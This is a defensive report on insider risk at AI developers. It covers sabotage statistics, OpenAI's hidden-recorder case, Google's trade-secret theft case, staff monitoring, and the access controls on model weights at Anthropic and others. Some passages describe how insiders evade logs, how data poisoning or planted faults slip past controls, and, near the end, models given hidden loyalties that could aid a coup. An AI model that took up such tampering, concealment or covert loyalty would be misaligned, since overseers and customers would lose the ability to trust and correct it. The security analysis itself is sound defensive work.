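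An AI developer has more accounts to close than Opexus did. A research engineer may have accounts on the company's own network, on a cloud provider's machines used to train models, with an outside firm that labels data, and on a government customer's platform. The developer directly controls only the first of these. On a classified network it cannot reach, it has to rely on the agency to remove the engineer's access. OpenAI plans to place cleared engineers with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would need to hear about a dismissal before the engineer does. Someone also has to collect laptops and identity cards, which is harder when the employee works from home.

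Employers would do well to follow the same steps for everyone who leaves, including a respected researcher who resigns on principle. If they cut access quickly only for people they distrust, each quick cut will amount to an accusation, and they will sometimes leave access open to someone they wrongly judged harmless.

### Forty-nine earlier saboteurs

*Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known research on computer sabotage by insiders. The researchers studied 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider mainly wanted to sabotage an organization or harm a particular person. They found the cases through public reports and Secret Service investigations, and reconstructed them from investigators' files, court records and interviews. They studied behavior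 as well as technology, including what had happened in each insider's working life before the attack.

The researchers found that 85% of the insiders had a grievance and that 92% of those grievances concerned work, so nearly four in five insiders had a grievance about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases.

A specific event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of cases. The most common trigger was losing a job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Former employees and contractors made up 59% of the 49 insiders. Of these, 48% had been fired, 38% had resigned, and 7% had been laid off. Fewer than half of the 49 still had authorized access at the time of the attack, which means that many had regained access or never lost it.

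About 62% of the insiders planned their attacks, and in 31% of cases someone else, often a coworker, knew something about the plans or activities. In most cases, colleagues or managers had noticed worrying behavior such as arguments, absences or declining work.

Muneeb Akhter fits the most common pattern, a dismissed technical worker taking revenge, except that he seems to have improvised. Tian, if ByteDance's account is right, belongs to the minority who were still employed. His alleged complaint about resources is the kind of workplace dispute the study often found. Das's case is the closest to a government customer's concerns because his attack followed a change of contractor on an Army system, but he seems to have been angry about losing the work rather than about what the Army did with it.

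### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers combined findings of this kind into a general model in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. They drew on cases of espionage, leaks and violence as well as sabotage. They argue that the risk of a serious hostile act builds as several factors accumulate, roughly in order, and that people rarely commit such an act because of a single flaw or bad day.

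A person starts with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, certain psychiatric conditions, poor social skills or risky associates. The person then comes under personal, professional or financial stress and begins to behave in ways that worry others, perhaps by quarreling, breaking security rules or showing an odd interest in systems outside the job. Finally, the organization responds badly, which may mean ignoring the behavior, investigating it poorly, or dismissing the person abruptly without considering what he might do next.

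The model is more useful than a list of suspicious traits because it includes the employer's response, which the employer can change. An employer can't change an engineer's past and has little control over a divorce or a debt, but it can decide how to handle a complaint. The two cases don't fit the model equally well.

| Stage | Tian at ByteDance, as alleged | The Akhters at Opexus |
|---|---|---|
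| Predisposition | None publicly known | Hacking convictions from 2015 |
| Stressor | Dispute over resources | Missing clearances for Sohaib, then dismissal |
| Worrying behavior | None publicly known before the tampering | Looking up a complainant's password |
| Employer's response | Unknown before the dismissal | Warned by a customer, fired both men and left one account open |

The Opexus case could be a textbook example, with something to notice at every stage. The ByteDance column is mostly empty, perhaps because the company has released so little information, or because the model would have given no warning about a talented intern who was annoyed about resources.

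The advice to cut access without notice is in some tension with the model, since an abrupt dismissal is one of the responses that Shaw and Sellers warn against. The employer can reduce this tension by treating the person considerately while still cutting access quickly. It can explain the decision, pay the person through a notice period, offer help with finding other work, and give the person someone to call.

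### Only the people who were caught

The 49 cases in the 2005 study and the cases behind the critical path were all discovered, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

Conspicuous, angry acts are overrepresented in such a sample. Employers notice a deleted database at once, and if they have just fired someone, they know whom to suspect. Work like Baker's would almost never be included. Many companies also don't disclose sabotage. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August and acknowledged it only after posts in October spread rumors about it. Without those posts, this case might have stayed secret too.

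The study found that 30% of the saboteurs had an arrest record, but it had no comparison group of employees who did no harm. *Cumulative Prevalence of Arrest From Ages 8 to 23 in a National Sample* (Brame et al., 2012) estimated that about 30% of young Americans have been arrested by the age of 23. On those figures, an arrest record is little help in predicting who will become a saboteur. A conviction for hacking government computers is much rarer and deserves far more weight.

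When sabotage is rare, even a real warning sign flags mostly innocent people. Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 employees, one of whom will commit sabotage, and one in five, or about 400, has a serious grievance about work. If 85% of saboteurs have such grievances, as in the study, the expected number of saboteurs among those 400 is 0.85, or about one in 470. An employee with a grievance is then roughly four times as likely as the average employee to be the saboteur, but a security team that investigated everyone with a grievance would wrong hundreds of people.

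Hindsight adds a further distortion. After an attack, investigators ask colleagues whether they noticed anything strange, and colleagues recall arguments and late arrivals that they would otherwise have forgotten. Nobody conducts such interviews about moody engineers who never attacked anything.

So the research is more useful for choosing precautions than for identifying suspects. Taking complaints seriously and closing accounts promptly are worthwhile even if the percentages are wrong.

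### Pressure from a government customer

No known saboteur at an AI developer was acting against a government customer. The idea that pressure from such a customer could lead to sabotage is therefore inferred from the critical-path model and from cases with more ordinary motives. It is still worth considering because government customers create several of the conditions that count as stressors in the model.

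An engineer might agree to build a tool for sorting equipment repair records, then learn a year later that the armed forces use it to help choose targets. Her pay and rank are unchanged, but she no longer has the job she accepted. This is an unmet expectation, which CERT researchers who continued the work on sabotage came to see as the usual starting point of an insider's anger. The "any lawful use" term makes such surprises more likely because the customer can widen its uses without reopening the contract, so the developer may never have to tell its staff or ask what they think.

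Breaking a promise probably raises the risk of sabotage more than widening a system's use does, because it gives the engineer someone inside the company to blame. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study were angry with their employers. An engineer who dislikes a defense ministry has no personal quarrel with her managers until they withdraw a pledge that helped persuade her to join. After Google dropped its weapons pledge, the known objectors protested openly or resigned, which is mildly reassuring about the risk of sabotage.

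Secrecy affects the later stages of the path. A manager may be unable to tell a worried engineer what a classified project is for, even when an explanation might have satisfied her. Fewer colleagues see her work, and those without clearance can't discuss it with her, so a change in her behavior may go unnoticed. Secrecy can also lower the risk, because people who strongly object to secret military work are unlikely to volunteer for it, and the staff on such projects may be more comfortable with the customer than the rest of the company is. No published figures show which effect is larger.

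Vetting can itself cause stress. Investigators may ask about debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, and an engineer born abroad may reasonably feel under suspicion, particularly after the Pentagon cited Anthropic's foreign employees as a danger. A refused clearance can cost someone a project or a job. At Opexus, a check by a customer, the FDIC, led to a dismissal, which led to the destruction of the customer's data. The FDIC was right to check, and the brothers' convictions were good grounds for concern. Opexus's mistake was to act on the result without preparing for how the brothers might react. A developer that expects some of its staff to fail government vetting should plan how to tell them and, where the reason for the failure allows it, have other work to offer.

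Threats against the company are the hardest to fit into the model. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic were stressors because they endangered employees' jobs and the value of their shares. But the threats came from outside, and employees who agreed with Anthropic's refusal had good reason to side with their managers. Damaging the Pentagon's AI model would have hurt the company they were defending and seemed to prove the Pentagon right. The danger would be greater at a company that promised to refuse, won its employees' support, and then gave in, because employees could blame their managers for giving in as well as the customer for the threat.

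Even there, the model predicts very few saboteurs. Most engineers under this kind of stress would have no history of serious rule-breaking, and most could leave for another employer, as the objectors at Google did. But the model describes people who become resentful and show it, so it could be wrong about the exceptions. Someone who calmly believed that sabotaging a targeting model would save lives might have a clean record, friendly relations with colleagues and no grievance. Watching employees for anger would miss such a person, and only checks on the work itself would have much chance of finding the fault.

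## The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room: how AI firms vet and monitor staff

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a meeting room that executives used. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineering lead at the company, for allegedly hiding it there. Staff found the recorder by searching the room, so they did not have to suspect anyone first. The case involves alleged eavesdropping and possibly theft rather than sabotage, since prosecutors have not suggested that Alfozan objected to OpenAI's customers or tried to damage a model. It has also made public an unusual amount of detail about how an AI developer monitors its staff.

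### Behind the television

OpenAI has a technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden microphones and cameras. The company told Forlini (*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026) that this team found the recorder during a sweep of the room. Someone had plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television and hidden it with toilet paper. According to the FBI, executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's "government engagements". Government officials attended some of the meetings. The recorder therefore put government customers' secrets at risk, although it could not affect the models they bought.

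The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, so the FBI relied on other evidence, described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. He had also asked a "productivity tool", presumably one that OpenAI provides to staff, about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Some of his questions were about where leaders met and where the company met with outside partners.

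The FBI says he did his technical research elsewhere, using his wife's account on a chatbot that the bureau did not name. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes some of the queries, which covered continuous recording, live listening and encrypting the memory card.

After the sweep, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On October 5 it filmed Alfozan going in and checking behind the television, where the recorder had been. The security team had found the recorder five days earlier, so some later reports are wrong to say the footage shows him planting it. At about the time he was filmed, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room.

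Forlini calls his return to the room on October 5 a breakdown in security. OpenAI says that between September 30 and October 9 it put him on leave, suspended his network access, took his equipment and restricted him from parts of the office. The visit may have been a breakdown, but OpenAI has not said publicly when each restriction began. The company was also coordinating with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, and it may have left the room accessible to see who came back.

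OpenAI says it "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this identified the employee. It did not explain what the models did. They might have analyzed the recorder's software or searched access records. The evidence in the complaint, mainly camera footage and search queries, is the kind human investigators have used for decades. OpenAI sells these models, so its praise for them deserves some caution.

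The company also called the recorder sophisticated, with encryption and a data transfer method meant to evade monitoring. The FBI's photograph shows the brand name of Seeed Studio, which sells inexpensive circuit boards to hobbyists and engineers. The recorder could be sophisticated even if it was built on a cheap board, because an engineer with a chatbot's help can now build something that once took a specialist. That is a good reason for other developers to sweep their own meeting rooms.

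### What remains unproven

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. At that point neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

In a motion of November 25, prosecutors said investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government and many of which may contain trade secrets, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and subject. Dozens of meetings is a lot for a device that reportedly sat in one room for several days, so he may have been recording for longer or by other means. OpenAI's October statement could still be true, because it did not cover conversations.

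Prosecutors have not publicly shown that Alfozan gave a recording to anyone. According to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), they base their argument for a Saudi connection on his messages and travel plans. A member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, to an AI venture in the kingdom, and he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby son for October 12. The day after his arrest, his wife and son left the United States on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for.

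The defense offers an innocent explanation for the travel. Alfozan has lived in the United States for 15 years, has been a permanent resident since 2020, and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. His lawyers say the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. *OpenAI bugging case comes to court* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the lawyers also counted 138 flight bookings in his email since January 2021, 96 of them one-way. This evidence is relevant to whether he would flee before trial, but it does not explain the recorder.

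The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, first kept Alfozan in jail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his bond, whatever the amount, and Tse compared the offer to a blank check. On November 24, Tse set bond at $1 million. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. Alfozan was to pay half, with three longtime friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

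The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives December 3 as the hearing date. His attorney says he has complied with every condition and does not intend to flee.

The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he worked for a foreign state to convict him. An employee might record executives to get ahead at work or to impress a future employer, and job offers from an engineer's home country are common enough in AI that one proves little. If the recordings and sorted transcripts are real, though, idle curiosity is an unlikely motive.

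### Nineteen months of copying at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, left evidence over a much longer period, but nobody investigated it for most of that time. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted him on charges of stealing Google's AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department said he transferred files from Google's network to his personal account. According to the indictment, he began uploading them in May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 a year later. Ding copied material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

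In December 2023 Google noticed him uploading more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after they began. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

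Google had the evidence in its logs throughout, but it had no reason to look at Ding's uploads among those of tens of thousands of employees, and his first explanation was plausible. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a US office so that Google's building records would show him at work.

In Alfozan's case, the logs also seem to have been more useful after the discovery than before it. An engineer who asks an internal tool about meeting rooms is probably trying to book one, so his questions looked suspicious only once the security team had found a recorder in an executive room. If that recorder was the first, the team found it within days, because they were looking for devices and did not have to interpret anyone's behavior.

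### Checking applicants

A conventional background check would probably have found nothing wrong with Alfozan, who had degrees from MIT and Berkeley, had worked at Meta for five years and was a lawful permanent resident. The Akhter twins, by contrast, had hacking convictions, which Opexus missed because it searched only seven years back. Better screening would have kept the twins out, but it can't predict what someone with a clean record will do a year after joining.

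Screening also has to verify applicants' identities. Anthropic wrote in the securities filing it made before going public in November 2026 that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The quoted passage does not identify the applicants or indicate whether any were hired.

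In July 2024 KnowBe4, which sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer who used a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which found no problem because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4 noticed the deception only when the laptop it had sent him started loading malicious software.

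A developer can make this harder by meeting new employees in person, comparing their faces with original documents, and handing over the first laptop at an office instead of mailing it. It can also call former managers on numbers it finds itself, since an impostor will supply numbers that accomplices answer. These steps cost little compared with an AI engineer's salary. They don't stop outsiders from putting pressure on genuine employees after they join, and Anthropic also warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could try to coerce or influence its staff in this way.

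### Closed floors and former intelligence officers

Most of what the public knows about security inside AI offices comes from the press. A Financial Times article that Constantin summarizes describes arrangements at three companies and cites a person familiar with each company's plans. The companies have confirmed only some of what the article reports.

| Measure | Developer | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
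| Personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring | Anthropic | The company, to the Financial Times |
| Recruits from US intelligence in "internal risk" jobs | Anthropic | Press report |
| Recruits from the CIA | OpenAI | Press report |
| Turnstiles, "tented spaces" and separate zones for private and public meeting rooms | OpenAI | Press report |
| A building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter | Meta | Press report |
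| Sweeps for hidden recorders | OpenAI | The company, to Forlini |
| A record of questions that an employee put to a workplace tool | OpenAI | The FBI's complaint |

Dividing an office into zones limits how many people can overhear a conversation or see a screen. It also makes strangers easier to notice. On a floor that only 30 people may enter, an unfamiliar person is worth questioning, but in an open office nobody would notice them. At Meta, even senior vice presidents reportedly need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab. But zoning works only if someone enforces it. Alfozan allegedly entered the executive room, which he had no authority to use.

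Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach people and have experience investigating suspects without alerting them. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council. An advisory council doesn't investigate employees, so its membership is weaker evidence of monitoring than the reported hires for "internal risk".

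These officers come from agencies where everyone has a clearance and has accepted intrusive checks as a condition of the job. Researchers at an AI developer have mostly agreed to much less. Some of them also object to selling models to intelligence agencies, and they may not trust a former CIA officer with a complaint about a contract with the CIA. A developer can reduce this problem by having someone outside the security team handle such complaints.

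### Searches, downloads and leaks

Companies can log which files an employee opens, what they download and where they send it. None of the developers has published a detailed account of what it logs. OpenAI's statement that it had no indication of stolen weights or code implies that it had access records to check, and the Ding indictment reveals that Google kept at least 19 months of network history. Both disclosures came only because a case went to court. (Stricter technical limits on who can copy the weights at all are a separate safeguard.)

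Developers also investigate leaks to journalists. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. A year later The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff give news stories about the company to a special version of ChatGPT. The tool can search internal documents, email and Slack messages, and it suggests which files contained the leaked facts and who had access to them.

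Such a search lists the people who could have leaked something, but it does not prove that any of them did. If 200 people read a memo, all 200 remain possible sources. The search could also point to an employee who lawfully reported wrongdoing, because that person will have opened the relevant documents too. Someone independent of the managers involved should review the list before anyone acts on it.

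### Crossing a boundary, or doing the job badly

Monitoring works best when a harmful act breaks a rule about who may do what, because software or a guard can check the act against the rule. Examples include taking a stolen file off the network and entering a room without permission. Ding's uploads broke such a rule, as did Alfozan's alleged visits to the executive room.

Baker, the hypothetical engineer who supplies poor training examples for a surveillance model, opens only files he is supposed to open and sends nothing to a personal account. His access log would look much like that of a colleague doing the job well, and he would never trigger an alert for unusual downloads.

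The logs might still help an investigator who already suspected him, for instance by showing that he spent an hour on work that took his colleagues a week, though a tight deadline could explain that. If he is careful, he will not write about his plan on a company account. Even Alfozan, who left many traces, allegedly used his employer's tool to ask about rooms but his wife's account to ask about recorders, which kept the most incriminating traces off OpenAI's systems.

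A change log will include the fault that Clark, the invented saboteur, plants. But if her job involves changing the same files every day, the harmful change will look like the others in the log. To identify it, another engineer has to read the change itself and understand what it does.

So a developer could spend heavily on turnstiles and former FBI agents, become much harder to steal from, and remain almost as exposed to a disaffected engineer as before. There is still good reason to guard against theft, which is the better-documented danger, with a conviction in one case and a prosecution in the other, while no AI developer has publicly identified anyone like Baker. But a government customer has reason to ask more questions when a supplier says that it monitors insiders, because the supplier may mean only that it watches for theft.

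### Privacy

US employers may generally monitor the accounts and devices they provide. Since 2020, California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, has required large employers to tell staff what kinds of personal information they collect and why. An employee may learn from such a notice that the company keeps her messages, but not whether anyone reads them or what would prompt someone to start.

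That uncertainty affects how staff behave. An insider-risk team that reads internal chat for signs of discontent will drive more conversations to private channels, such as the Signal group that opponents of Google's Pentagon contract used. The team can avoid some of this by publishing what it looks for. Alerts about bulk downloads or entry to closed rooms reveal very little about anyone's opinions, and a company could tell its staff about them without helping a thief much.

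The developers' public answers are general. OpenAI says it protects its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic describes its vetting as strict. In these answers, the companies explain why they monitor staff, but not how long they keep the records, who can search them or whether an employee can challenge a finding.

### Suspicion by nationality

Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, and the Pentagon has cited Anthropic's foreign employees as a danger. An employer could easily conclude that it should watch foreigners more closely. That conclusion has some basis, because governments can put pressure on citizens abroad through relatives at home and find it easier to approach people who share a language and acquaintances.

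The known cases still do not justify screening staff by nationality. Prosecutors look hard for foreign spies, so foreign citizens are likely to be overrepresented among those cases. The twins who destroyed government databases at Opexus were from Virginia. A nationality filter would also flag a great many people, almost all of them innocent. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Federal law also forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs subject to national security requirements.

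The US government has already tried a campaign centered on one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in 2018 to pursue economic espionage. Several cases against academics collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor. Agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department ended the program in 2022, after critics said it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended it, denied that prosecutors had acted out of bias but accepted that the program had created a harmful perception.

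OpenAI's published statements about Alfozan describe what he allegedly did but do not mention his nationality, which the Justice Department put in the headline of its announcement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said publicly whether it monitors foreign employees differently.

A developer can address the real risk without screening staff by nationality. It can run the same checks on everyone with access to sensitive work, warn them how foreign governments' recruiters operate, and ask them to report approaches. Alfozan allegedly exchanged messages with a Saudi royal and ministry officials for months. Many engineers with family abroad will get similar messages and want nothing to do with them. They are more likely to tell the security team if they expect advice and have no reason to fear an investigation.

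## How Anthropic and other developers limit what one employee can do

Background checks and office security help a developer decide whom to trust. Access controls restrict what any employee can do alone, which limits the damage when the developer trusts the wrong person. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its controls. It introduced many of them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

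Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filters on the public service block some of that help, but a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without them. The ASL-3 protections therefore combine filters with more than 100 new security controls, which Anthropic chose mainly to stop people from stealing weights.

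### Reaching the weights and getting them out

Anthropic requires two-person authorization, which it calls "two-party control", for access to model weights. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Neither an employee acting alone nor a hacker who has taken over one employee's account can get access through this process. Because few people have access at any moment, the security team has less to monitor.

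In October 2024, Anthropic also outlined plans to give researchers tools for working with a model without accessing its weights directly, and to plant fake weights on its systems as bait. No job requires opening the fake weights, so anyone who opens them attracts attention.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. A large model's weights can fill terabytes of storage, so the limits make them slow to copy out. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 10 megabits per second, copying them out would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice the traffic and block it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and has not published the rate. It can't set the rate very low on systems that also have to send answers to customers.

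Employees' computers run only software on an approved list. This blocks simpler kinds of malicious software, including programs an employee installs by mistake. It does less to stop a dishonest employee, who can misuse approved programs. Linwei Ding copied Google's secrets into an ordinary note-taking app, which such a list would probably have allowed.

Anthropic also requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and protection against insiders. This requirement matters to agencies that get Claude through a partner's government cloud.

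### The insiders ASL-3 left out

ASL-3 covers theft by "basic insiders", employees who have no access to systems that process model weights. It does not cover insiders working for a state or "sophisticated insiders", who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" refers to an employee's permissions, not skill.

Anthropic's best-known control, two-person authorization, applies to employees who can get access to the weights. These employees are by definition sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects against sophisticated insiders.

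Anthropic added this exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Its reasons are in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company thought weapons were most likely to become a problem if large numbers of people could use an unguarded model. It also thought a prompting trick that reliably defeats the filters could more easily give them that access than a theft could, and that few employees were capable of theft. For models that can do AI research, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the models themselves.

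Critics objected that Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it. This could mean that it had been failing to meet the requirement, although nobody outside the company could tell. They also objected that Anthropic had not said how many employees could request access or what counted as a system that processes weights, so the exclusion might cover much of the technical staff. They thought theft mattered a great deal for models that can do AI research, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

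Hackers often break in by hijacking an employee's account, so critics also doubted that Anthropic could keep out criminal gangs without protecting itself against its own staff. Two-person authorization partly answers this, since a hijacked account still needs a security key and a second person's approval. It is a weaker answer to a foreign intelligence service, which could recruit an employee who has a key and a plausible reason to use it. (The same critics acknowledged that most other developers had promised less.)

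### RAND's scale and Anthropic's current policy

Developers often measure their security on a scale from the research organization RAND (2024), which published it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialized in insider threats. The study lists 38 ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote it. It then defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

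| RAND level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 are different standards, despite their similar names. A company whose security measures don't cover threats from employees with access to weights would struggle to claim level 3 on RAND's scale.

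Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has been in effect since July 8. The company used to promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

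Anthropic's recommendations are much stricter about insiders. Under them, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would probably need to restrict everyone, including the chief executive, and reach roughly RAND's security level 4 against outside attackers. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expects from future models. Its strictest advice about insiders therefore now applies to Anthropic itself, though the advice isn't binding.

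In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the recommendation to guard against insiders, including the chief executive. He also thinks Anthropic should try hard to do at least what it wants to require of everyone. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, is more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep, but notes that outsiders still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

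Anthropic has one goal that would cover the insiders it left out in 2025. By January 1, 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by people or models. It calls this "eyes on everything". This is a public target that the company can change, and the monitoring would detect misuse of access without necessarily preventing it.

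### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described similar restrictions in a June 2024 post about its research computers. Several people had to approve access to stored weights, approvals expired, and the research network could send data only to listed destinations. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Its security controls include giving each employee only the access their job requires.

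OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) is mainly about containing models, but some of its measures would also affect employees. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The records should help show what an employee asked a model to do. The company has also restricted models' internet access, which could make it harder for an employee to send weights out of the same systems.

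The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with level 2 on RAND's scale for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 3 or 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Level 3 implies some protection against insiders, but the framework doesn't specify how Google would provide it.

Before running a program, Google's production systems check that a second engineer has reviewed its code. The rule covers software across the company, and Google has said that one purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders. It is more relevant to Clark, the hypothetical engineer who plants a fault, than any limit on copying weights.

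### Theft and tampering

RAND's 2024 study covers only theft, which copies a model without changing it. The study leaves out a model's integrity, meaning its freedom from unauthorized changes. Someone can tamper with a model without taking anything, so developers that measure their security against RAND's levels can score well and still be vulnerable to tampering.

Restricting access to model weights and requiring approval for training runs do not stop Baker, who supplies poor training examples for a surveillance model. He never needs to open or copy the weights, but his examples change them when a colleague with every necessary approval starts the training run.

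| Control | Stealing the weights | Clark's planted fault | Baker's poor examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow it down | No effect | No effect |
| Two-person authorization for weights | Stops someone acting alone | Helps only if she edits the weights directly | No effect |
| Review of code | Can catch changes that weaken security | Can catch it | No effect unless someone reviews the data too |
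| Records of data origin | No effect | Help if the fault is in the data | Show which examples are his |
| Signed model versions | No effect | Reveal a change made after approval | No effect |
| Independent testing | No effect | May find it | May find a weak model, but not the reason |

Controls on model weights don't prevent the theft of other important information, such as research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this know-how, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limits on outgoing data can't stop such leaks, and the recorder in OpenAI's meeting room would have captured this kind of information.

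### Checking the work

Since 2025, Anthropic has required extra reviews of some changes to the code that handles weights and security. Particular teams own the most sensitive parts, and every change carries a cryptographic signature that identifies who made it and reveals later alterations. Clark would need a colleague to approve her change, and it would carry her signature. But reviewers have to understand a change to catch a problem in it, and reviewers at xAI missed one bad line in Grok's instructions.

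Training data needs the same treatment. A developer can record where each example came from, who labeled it and who changed it later. The main use of these records is to let someone else check a random sample of each person's work. Suppose a second labeler disagrees with most engineers on about 4% of examples but with one engineer on 11%. Whether that engineer is malicious or careless, the developer can replace the examples, and the government agency gets a better model.

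Anthropic tried a broader check, in which it searched a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for conflicts with Claude's constitution, its published principles for the model. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the check had found nothing its existing reviews were missing, so it no longer runs the check routinely. A recent rerun also found nothing. These results are mildly reassuring about blatant tampering, but the check would miss Baker's examples, since a badly labeled surveillance file doesn't conflict with any principle in the constitution.

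A signed model version lets a customer confirm that it is running the model the developer approved. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the worry that very capable attackers might alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to use the model for their own ends. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all text that passes between its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless error.

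If Clark's fault is already in the weights when the developer signs them, the signature will still be valid. A signature on the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, where both unauthorized changes to Grok were made. A customer should ask for signatures on the prompt and the filters too.

Baker and Clark can't influence independent testers, at least if the testers choose their own tests, but the testers' access can be limited. Anthropic has recently committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with more access to models and internal information than such evaluators usually get. These evaluators could compare a model with its training records, which a government customer normally can't do.

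### Hidden loyalties

An insider might also want a model that works well but secretly serves one person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that a few people at an AI developer, possibly including its leaders, could give a model a hidden loyalty to themselves. If armed forces then came to depend on the model, it might help those people seize power. The model could also pass this loyalty on to later models it helped build. The report recommends audits for hidden loyalties and protection against tampering by senior executives as well as junior staff.

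Ordinary acceptance tests would do little to detect a model with a hidden loyalty, because it would look like a good product until the loyalty mattered. No real case has become public, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers build a hidden property into a model and ask others to find it.

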